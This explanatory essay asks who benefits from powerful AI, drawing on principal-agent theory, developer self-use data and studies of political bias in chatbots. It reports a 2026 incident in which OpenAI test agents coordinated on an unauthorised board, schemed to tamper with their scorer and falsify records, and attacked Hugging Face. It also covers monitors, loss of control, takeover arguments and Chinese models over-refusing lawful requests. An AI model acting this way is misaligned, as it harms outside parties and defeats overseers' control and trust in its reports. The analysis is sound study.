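# Whom a powerful AI system serves, and who gets the benefits

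## What does it mean for an AI system to serve its controller?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train the most capable AI systems. Their models write software, draft reports and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and the companies hope to build systems that outdo people at almost all intellectual work. Governments buy these systems, regulate them and increasingly treat them as a matter of national power. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and everyone else has reason to ask who will be better off if these companies succeed.

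One answer is that a powerful AI system will serve its builder. An organisation that builds such a system, or a large collective of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own), will presumably use it to solve its own problems. The weak form of this claim is that the system will solve its builder's problems, and the strong form is that it will solve only those.

The strong form can't be literally true of any organisation that sells things. A baker, for example, earns a living by solving the problem of people who want bread. The strong form makes more sense as a claim that the builder gets most of the benefit from whatever the system solves, and others see little of it. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, argues something close to this when she writes that the financial incentives of large technology firms will probably skew the pursuit of artificial general intelligence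 (AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual work) towards their own profits. Her argument is about what the firms will try to do, and whether they can do it depends on much else.

The developer, customer and controller of an AI system are often different parties. The developer trains the system, the customer buys or deploys it, and the user gives it a task. The controller is whoever can in practice direct, retrain, restrict or switch off the system. A principal is a person or body that a human or artificial agent has the job of acting for.

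For an organisation's AI to benefit that organisation alone, five conditions must hold together:

- Obedience: the system does what its controller directs.
- Direction: the organisation is that controller, rather than its supplier, its customer or its government.
- Unity: the people in charge use the system for the whole organisation and not just for themselves.
- Capture: the value that the system creates reaches the organisation as profit or power, instead of passing to buyers and rivals.
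- Retention: no tax, law, pledge or political pressure makes the organisation hand its gains on.

The weak form requires obedience, direction and unity. The strong form requires all five conditions, so it is a much more demanding claim than it sounds. As an illustration, if each condition had an independent four-in-five chance of holding, all five would hold about one time in three. Independence is doubtful, though, because a ruling group with a perfectly obedient system is also better placed to resist anyone who would make it share. Each condition can also hold in part, so the answer will usually be a share of the gains rather than a plain yes or no.

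### Companies as slow superintelligences

A collective intelligence is a group of minds, human or artificial, organised to solve problems together that no member could solve alone. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as one of three ways an intellect could surpass human intellect. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, distinguishes the three. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It does best at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, much as people do things that other animals can't.

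A corporation is a collective superintelligence, up to a point. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that Bostrom reserves the term for groups far stronger than any that exist. Still, a large company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But it can't write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hires, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to develop Einstein's theory of general relativity. Companies are also slow. In an example from the reading group's guide, someone steals chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but only as fast as any single person would, and any thinking the company itself did about theft went into procedures it drew up months or years before.

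The experimental evidence modestly favours groups over individuals. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects studies in which groups mostly did better, with some odd exceptions. In a 1938 study, groups were better at solving crosswords and completing limericks but not at making crosswords. In a 1952 study, teams of four did no better than pairs at a game of twenty questions. Even a very capable collective can serve its own interests badly, as a reader's comment beneath the article illustrates. The commenter notes that a company's share price commonly rises when it fires its chief executive, which means that many outsiders had recognised a mistake the company went on making for years.

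AI would remove some of these limits, since a developer can copy a program exactly, run it faster on better hardware and pass what one copy learns to the others. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a high bar for artificial superintelligence. Such a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A group of that many experts is roughly the size of a research field or a large corporation. The paper adds that one such system might consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A company that owned one would in effect own a second organisation that was larger and faster than itself.

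Much writing on superintelligence pictures the system as an agent that pursues a goal of its own by whatever means work. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that engineers produce AI systems to perform tasks, and that a collection of such services, however capable, need not add up to a single agent with a single goal. A translation service could become better than any human translator and still do nothing except translate. The collection could even include a service that develops new services, guided at each step by concrete human goals. Agents would then be one class of product among others, and obedience would look much more like the ordinary reliability of a tool.

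Drexler lists among the risks that AI services could empower bad actors, support addictive applications and still help people build dangerous agents. He also leaves open how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging in a large system of services. For the claim about builders, his account implies that it is easier to get AI to obey but more pressing to settle who directs it, because a service that follows orders will work for anyone able to give them.

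### Two agency problems

Economists call the difficulty of getting someone else to act for you the principal-agent problem. The philosopher John Danaher, in a commentary on Bostrom for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains it with a house purchase. A buyer with no time to view houses hires an agent to do it. The agent wants the fee and won't have to live in the house, and the buyer can't tell how many houses the agent viewed or how hard the agent bargained. The problem arises because the agent's interests differ from the buyer's and the agent has information the buyer lacks. Shareholders have the same problem with their company's managers, which is why companies pay managers partly in shares and set up boards to watch them.

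*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a clean theoretical solution for a special case in which only the agent knows what a project will cost. If the agent has enough money and doesn't mind risk, the principal can in effect sell the project to the agent for a lump sum equal to the project's expected returns. The agent then keeps all the returns, and so has an incentive to choose the most productive action. An AI system has no money to pay the lump sum. Usually no such arrangement is available, and the principal has to trade off the total value of the project against the share the principal keeps.

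Bostrom sees two agency problems in building a superintelligence. The first is between the sponsor and the developer. Whoever funds the project, perhaps a government or a group of wealthy backers, needs the engineers to act in the sponsor's interest. Danaher regards this as a standard problem, awkward but familiar. The second, which Bostrom calls the control problem, is between the developer and the system. According to *Superintelligence 13*, the reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, the usual remedy of watching how the agent behaves isn't enough here, so the developer has to limit what the system can do or shape its goals.

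Not everyone accepts that the control problem is so special. The same guide quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks that people will simply reprogram AI systems whose decisions they dislike. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that good values matter less than the social institutions that keep the peace, because those institutions are why people can trust their neighbours. Kelly's reply works only if somebody notices the bad decision in time and can still act on it. Hanson's seems stronger, because human contracts also rely heavily on institutions.

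The two problems cover only part of the claim. The problem between developer and system concerns obedience. The problem between sponsor and developer concerns direction and, when both belong to the same organisation, unity. Neither covers capture and retention, which can fail even when every engineer, manager and machine has done exactly what the owner asked.

### Why no instruction covers every case

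A principal could in theory prevent all conflict with what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one, partly because just twenty yes-or-no circumstances make more than a million possible situations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means the promise to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas turn out rotten, though it looks complete. People fail to foresee contingencies, or foresee them and decide that drafting the clause isn't worth the trouble, or leave out terms that no court could check. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then.

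The instructions that developers give to AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the designer writes a reward function that assigns a value to every combination of situation and action, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers can't think of everything, specifying each further detail takes effort, and for some goals nobody yet knows how to train a system.

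An AI system should in one respect be easier to direct than a human employee, because its designer gives it its goal, whereas an employee has interests of their own and needs pay or supervision to put the employer's first. But the system pursues the reward as written. If that differs from what the designer wanted, the system and the designer are in a strategic game in which each does well at the other's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system weakly strategic and expect to find it in quite ordinary settings. A strongly strategic system would go further and rewrite its own reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people. A system that predicts its designer is about to change the reward, and withholds information to prevent the change, falls between the two.

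Incomplete contracts mostly work anyway because law and custom fill the gaps. A court will read an exception for rotten peas into the promise, though most traders would never need to go to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI research to aim at systems that can draw on the same norms. Success would complicate the strong form of the claim, because norms and laws exist largely to protect people outside the contract. A system that fills gaps as a decent employee would is already giving some weight to people other than its controller.

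### Instructions, intentions, interests

Should the system fill the gaps with what the principal said, what the principal meant, or what would be good for the principal? *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six possible targets. Suppose the research director of a drug company asks a system for a compound that lowers blood pressure. A system that follows instructions could supply any compound that does this, even a poison. A system that follows expressed intentions looks for one that patients can safely take. Revealed preferences are those shown by the director's behaviour, so if the director has always dropped projects aimed at poor countries, the system drops them too. Ideal preferences are what the director would want with better information and clearer reasoning. Interests are what is actually good for the person or body the system serves, whether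 or not they want it. Values are moral beliefs and principles, and a system that follows them treats the patients as mattering for their own sake.

Companies find preferences the most convenient of these, because clicks and choices are easy to count. *Position* (2024), a review of the goals researchers have proposed for alignment, lists the objections to relying on preferences: people prefer things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and adapt their wishes to their circumstances until those wishes are a poor guide to what they want or deserve. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) warns that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical.

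The same paper notes that research has mostly pictured a single human operator. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether only the user should count, or whether developers must also consider the goals and well-being of others. With a company, the difficulty arises even before outsiders are considered, because the research director, the board and the shareholders may each intend something different. In that case, "the company's intentions" means the intentions of whoever prevailed.

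Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define a system as aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives which that party intends to pursue, and as developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives that its developers intend. This definition falls under intentions on Gabriel's list, and it doesn't require those intentions to be wise, or good for the developer or anyone else. Uuk and colleagues also point out that developer-alignment can leave users with less control, because a system may refuse a user's instruction that conflicts with its training. A developer may also be able to keep control of a misaligned system by containing it with enough safety measures, though Uuk and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether this could work for very capable systems.

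### A drug company and the five conditions

Suppose a company builds a system to discover drugs. Genewein and colleagues mention a similar system that already runs tournaments between competing hypotheses to find new uses for existing medicines. To use invented figures, say the new drugs are worth $100 billion a year to patients and their insurers, and the company charges $30 billion for them. The buyers' consumer surplus, the value they receive above the price they pay, is $70 billion. Research and manufacturing cost $5 billion, which leaves a profit of $25 billion, and the company pays $5 billion of that in taxes. Everything has gone to plan, and the company keeps $20 billion, a fifth of what the drugs are worth to patients and their insurers.

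Now suppose the system fails to do what the company wants. The company rewards it for compounds that score well in a simulated trial, and it learns to find compounds that exploit flaws in the simulation. If the company notices late, it has spent its research budget on drugs that don't work. If neither the company nor the regulator notices, the mistake harms patients too. Rivals may gain a little, but on the whole nobody benefits from this kind of failure.

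Direction fails when somebody else has the final say over the system. If the company built the system on a model it rents from an AI developer, the developer can raise the price, change the model or train it to refuse work on certain compounds. If the developer sees that the results are valuable, it might demand a share of them or go into the drug business itself. A government could also order the system to work on a vaccine in an epidemic or on weapons research in a war. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about what a supplier may forbid and what a state may demand. In all these cases the system still works well, but the gains go to the developer or the state.

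A failure of unity is harder to see from outside, because the system obeys and the company directs it. The system might find two promising compounds. One would treat a common disease and earn steadily for fifteen years. The other would earn less but produce good news within two years, in time for the chief executive's bonus. If the executive picks the second, the system has faithfully served its controller at the shareholders' expense. Employees can lose in a similar way if managers first use the system to work out whom they can dismiss.

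The public does best when the company fails to capture the value. If three rivals own equally good systems and find similar compounds, competition might push the company's revenue down from $30 billion to $8 billion and its profit before tax to $3 billion, leaving buyers with $92 billion of the value. Genewein and colleagues think it highly plausible that the intellectual work today's AI can do will become a commodity, cheap and available from interchangeable suppliers. If so, a company couldn't count on the system itself for a lasting advantage and would need patents, private data, factories or the trust of doctors. Only the weak form of the claim holds under such competition, since the system did find the drugs the company asked for.

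Retention concerns the $25 billion that the company has already captured. A higher tax would move some of it to the treasury, a price cap to patients, a founder's pledge to whoever the pledge names, and nationalisation to the public as owner. Retention works differently if a state builds the system instead, because no higher authority can tax a state. Only its own citizens, its allies or a treaty could make it share, and citizens can do so only where those in power still need their support.

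## Do AI systems do what their developers direct them to do?

When an AI developer uses its own models for its own work, it is also the customer and the user, so nobody else's instructions compete with its own. This makes such work the most literal test of whether AI systems do what their developers direct them to do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures showing that AI does a large and growing share of the work of building their next models. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents also broke into another company's systems during a test.

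### AI developers as their own customers

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts only lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude in its records. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

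A large share of the code doesn't mean an equally large share of the progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its best model, than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, distrusts surveys of this kind, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

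How often people have to step in matters more for obedience. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, even on the hardest tasks. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, a job that would normally have taken two or three days. However, Claude also graded the sessions, and it counted one as a success if the agent clearly finished the task without needing correction, so the success rate could include sessions where the agent cut a corner without anyone noticing.

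Claude can also do research on a question that someone else has chosen. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which it gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for roughly $18,000. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

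Choosing a research direction seems harder. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models what they would have done next. A judging model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index, one of the metrics in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index borrows its scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from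 a general prompt while a person supervises. Using Slack messages and other internal records, Anthropic placed 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI's work is risky.

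OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning makes up a tiny part of what the agents produce. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once. Here too, an AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded.

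All these figures come from the companies themselves, but METR has since checked part of Anthropic's account. It examined the company's internal data from mid-August to late October and interviewed staff. In November it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that much of the speed-up came from AI assistance. It warned that progress on messier work, which is harder to grade, may not have sped up in the same way, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating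 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

The weak form of the claim therefore already holds for much of the work inside these two companies. But in most of that work, the agent has a goal it can reach and a person looks at the result. In July, OpenAI saw what could happen when the goal was out of reach and nobody looked at the result.

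### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests hacking ability. Each agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data, called the flag, to prove that it got in. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running the test with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. The test's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw didn't allow a break-in.

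Many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and came across each other. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, says in a summary with the same title that the agents had a universal cheat for the test within four hours.

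The agents held back from using it because they assumed the scoring program would read the record of each run and reject any flag not won in the intended way. So they spent the next days on large joint projects to fool the scorer, tamper with it or alter their own records. One agent organised hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest. One of the joint projects grew into an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 agents took part. METR thinks the main aim was to find out how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

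METR found reasoning in which agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, so they hadn't simply misunderstood their instructions. At least one agent described the activity as malicious in its reasoning and took no part, according to a reader's comment beneath *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong.

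The attack does not appear to have benefited anyone. Hugging Face was the victim. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack, but instead it had to answer for a break-in, and then its own research infrastructure was compromised. Even if a passing score counts as a benefit to an agent, the agents gained little from the attack. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check they were trying so hard to defeat, and the cheat from the first few hours would have worked.

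Agents that try to tamper with their own scorer come close to being what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call "strongly strategic". These agents also worked as a group, dividing the labour in a way that nobody at OpenAI had set up. A collective intelligence can evidently form inside an organisation and work on a problem that the organisation doesn't have.

The evidence has some gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so numerous and long that they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it, and that METR took no payment but accepted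 free use of OpenAI's models. A commenter on LessWrong was unimpressed by these terms and wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes.

### Will obedience get better or worse?

Developers have a strong commercial reason to stop agents from acting against their directions. Few customers will pay for an agent that might attack a stranger's servers, and a developer can't hand its research to agents it doesn't trust. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which its agents trained on 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In September it began publishing regular reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter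 of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic runs about 30,000 research and engineering agents at a time on its main internal platform, and an automatic monitor screens every action before it happens. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000.

AI might even do much of the work of correcting these failures. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher can also do safety research, and the agents that closed 97% of the gap in Anthropic's experiment were working on a real supervision problem. That result hasn't transferred cleanly so far, but if it holds up on larger models, better AI would make obedience easier to achieve.

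The commercial argument has weaknesses, though. A developer has reason to spend on obedience only up to the amount it would itself lose from disobedience, and in July part of the loss fell on Hugging Face. Developers also profit from moving quickly. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. This may be safe if the other models are less dangerous, but it shows how quickly a company finds another use for idle chips. At Anthropic, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July. The company calls this figure conservative because, when work helped safety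 and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

Having a reason to solve a problem also doesn't mean that anyone has solved it. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI systems that fully build their own successors. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist warned of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

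Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing critics of AI development, think no amount of commercial pressure will be enough to make powerful AI systems do what their developers direct. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training strengthens whatever inner workings produce good scores, and these may not aim at what the developer intended. Evolution, for example, selected people for having children and gave them a taste for sex and sugar, and people now use contraception and artificial sweeteners. The difference between a system's aims and its developer's may hardly show while the system is weak. But the book argues that a system far more capable than people could achieve its aims without them, and would have no reason to leave them the resources they need to live. Developers also couldn't learn by trial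 and error, because their methods would have to work the first time they were used on a system powerful enough to defeat its developers.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody can win a race to own the first superintelligence, because its builder, the builder's shareholders and the builder's government would die along with everyone else. Even the weak form of the claim about builders would then be false.

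Anthropic says that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. But it says models might also be aligned and skilled enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they can't. Anthropic says it is least certain about this part of the future. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. She was speaking for herself, not METR.

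What happened in July only partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. It fits their view that training for good scores can produce a system that pursues a high score by means its developer never wanted. But the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them, not pursuing an unrelated goal, and they didn't stop anyone from switching them off. The further claim that a system would kill everyone for its own purposes depends on an argument about much more capable systems, which no experiment on present ones can settle.

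Laboratory studies don't settle the question either. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 of them for evidence of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the odds. Two studies of reward hacking found that models went from simple gaming to tampering directly with their rewards, though rarely, and that the usual remedies didn't fully stop it. The two available studies of self-replication disagreed. All 19 studies used systems from mid-2025 or earlier, and none scored highly on whether its results would carry over to the real world. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, was a real incident, at least for Hugging Face.

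The evidence so far best fits a less sweeping forecast, in which agents obey on ordinary tasks but start to break rules when they can't succeed by following them. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the ExploitGym agents ever used the message board. The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had tasks they couldn't complete. But more than half of the agents that found the board joined the attack. Having a task they couldn't complete and seeing many others already breaking the rules may each have pressured agents to break them too, and METR's figures can't separate the two effects.

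If this forecast is right, failures would come where an organisation most wants help. A company that asks for a treatment nobody has found, or a ministry that wants its budget balanced by Friday, often can't know in advance whether the task is possible. Even at a rate of one blocked decision in 47,000, the monitor stopped over 21,000 in August, because Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Some were presumably honest mistakes or false alarms. An organisation without such a monitor would have let all of them through.

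METR wants independent investigators to look for the causes of incidents like July's. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would ask whether particular training runs rewarded this behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies would remove the cause. If investigators trace the behaviour to a few badly designed training environments, and the next models give up honestly when a task is impossible, the commercial optimists will have a good case. If more capable models keep finding new ways to cheat after each fix, Yudkowsky and Soares will look more convincing.

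### When nobody is in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably attain them. By this definition, control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and people can lose it without any AI gaining it. In the July attack, for example, OpenAI lost control of its test, but the agents didn't end up in charge of anything. OpenAI also kept control at a higher level, since it could still shut down the service and pause training.

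Control also requires someone to notice what is happening, decide what to do and intervene in time. The attack on Hugging Face wound down on 12 July because many of the agents' runs ended, and OpenAI shut down the training service eight days later. If the agents had kept going or worked faster, that delay could have mattered a great deal.

If an AI system disobeys only occasionally, who controls it still matters a lot. The controller decides which tasks to give it, how much to spend on monitoring, whether to warn the people at risk and when to stop. The same model would therefore lead to very different results under a cautious owner than under a reckless one.

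Who directs a powerful AI system matters much less if the system doesn't obey at all. A public laboratory that wants to share the benefits and a company that wants to keep them would get the same result from a system that ignored them both. Transferring the system from one to the other wouldn't help anybody, and neither would a promise to share the profits. People who think this outcome likely therefore care more about whether anyone builds such a system than about who does, while those who think it unlikely have more reason to worry about a small group with an obedient system. Which outcome would be worse is a moral question as well as a technical one.

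## Do AI systems favour the views and interests of their makers?

Most people who use AI ask questions of a chatbot that someone else trained, and they assume it will try to help them. The user appears to be the principal for each question, but the company that made the chatbot chose the training data, trained the model and may have written instructions that the user can't see. The company has therefore had several chances to make the answer serve its own interests too.

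If chatbots favour their makers, a maker benefits from the work they do for other people, without having to give an order each time. The claim that a powerful AI system will serve its builder would then also apply when outsiders use the system. Researchers have looked for such favouritism in political answers, in advice about products and jobs, and in models trained to hide a loyalty.

### How nineteen models describe politicians

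Asking a model directly about its politics works badly because the answer often changes with the wording of the question. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) instead asked 19 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They did this in as many of the six official United Nations languages as each model supported. They also tagged the people for traits such as support for the European Union, to work out which kinds of political figure each model favoured.

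Both the language of the question and the developer's home country affected the ratings. American models answering in English gave much better ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, while the Chinese models gave much better ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

American models also differed from one another. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. That fits what many people believe about the two companies, but the models from OpenAI and Anthropic came out close to Grok, which few people would expect from the companies' reputations. Buyl and colleagues compared models with one another, not with their builders' opinions,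 so the title of their paper slightly overstates what they measured. They also had too little information about how developers built the models to look for causes.

A model can come to favour its maker, or its maker's government, in four ways. The text it learns from may already contain the bias. The developer may train the bias in deliberately, as the developers of the German model Teuken did when they set out to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Whoever deploys the model may introduce the bias through hidden instructions. Or the law may compel the developer to restrict what the model will say. The cause determines who benefits from the bias and who could remove it.

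### What Chinese models won't discuss

Legal compulsion is easiest to see in China, where rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A developer whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025.

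Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five models from elsewhere refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

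Pan and Xu also tested some innocent explanations for the refusals. If the only cause were Chinese-language training text, the same models should have answered freely in English. They refused less in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. If the Chinese models were just weaker, or built for customers with other tastes, the gap should have been as wide on harmless topics, and it wasn't. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one based on a version from before the rules took effect. A single model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the law caused the refusals, but compliance with the law explains the pattern better than the alternatives.

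*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a more controlled experiment. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in another country and 28.5% of those set in invented cities. The Chinese model Kimi gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but directed the user to official channels when the same petition was set in Chinese cities.

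The refusals match the state's concerns more closely than the developers' commercial interests. Chinese models refused 33% of requests that only expressed a political opinion and 60% of requests that would bring people together. Even among requests that supported the government, refusals rose from 24% for opinions to 54% for gatherings, although a company has no obvious commercial reason to refuse to help a customer organise a pro-government rally. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but suppressed posts that could help people organise.

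Even the state may not get what it wants. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When the researchers asked three of the four models to classify such requests, they correctly identified them as not organising anyone about 95% of the time, so these three weren't refusing out of confusion. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may block too much because the penalty for blocking too little is worse. But rulers also learn about corruption and failed policies from public criticism, and they lose some of that information when models refuse to help write it.

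Other results from the experiment are harder to interpret. American models refused 23% of requests set in China and none set in other real countries, although China's rules for its own developers can't explain their caution. When the researchers wrote in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank from about 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because Chinese models often avoided a question in Chinese without openly refusing it. A separate test of whether Chinese developers' models were especially cautious about politics, compared with other sensitive subjects, was inconclusive.

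In September 2025, the US standards agency, NIST, announced results from CAISI, its centre for testing AI. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The underlying rates are less dramatic than that ratio. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, one of the DeepSeek models matched such talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. For a later Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST put the figures at about 7% in English and 26% in Chinese.

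NIST is hardly a neutral judge. Its announcement quotes the commerce secretary on "American vs. adversary AI" and reports no comparable test of whether American models repeat misleading claims by their own government. Still, its results agree with those of academic researchers who used different questions and models.

Of the five conditions, direction is the one that is not met here. The developer trains and runs the model, but the state makes the final decisions on political subjects, and the developer gets permission to stay in business.

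### State media in American models

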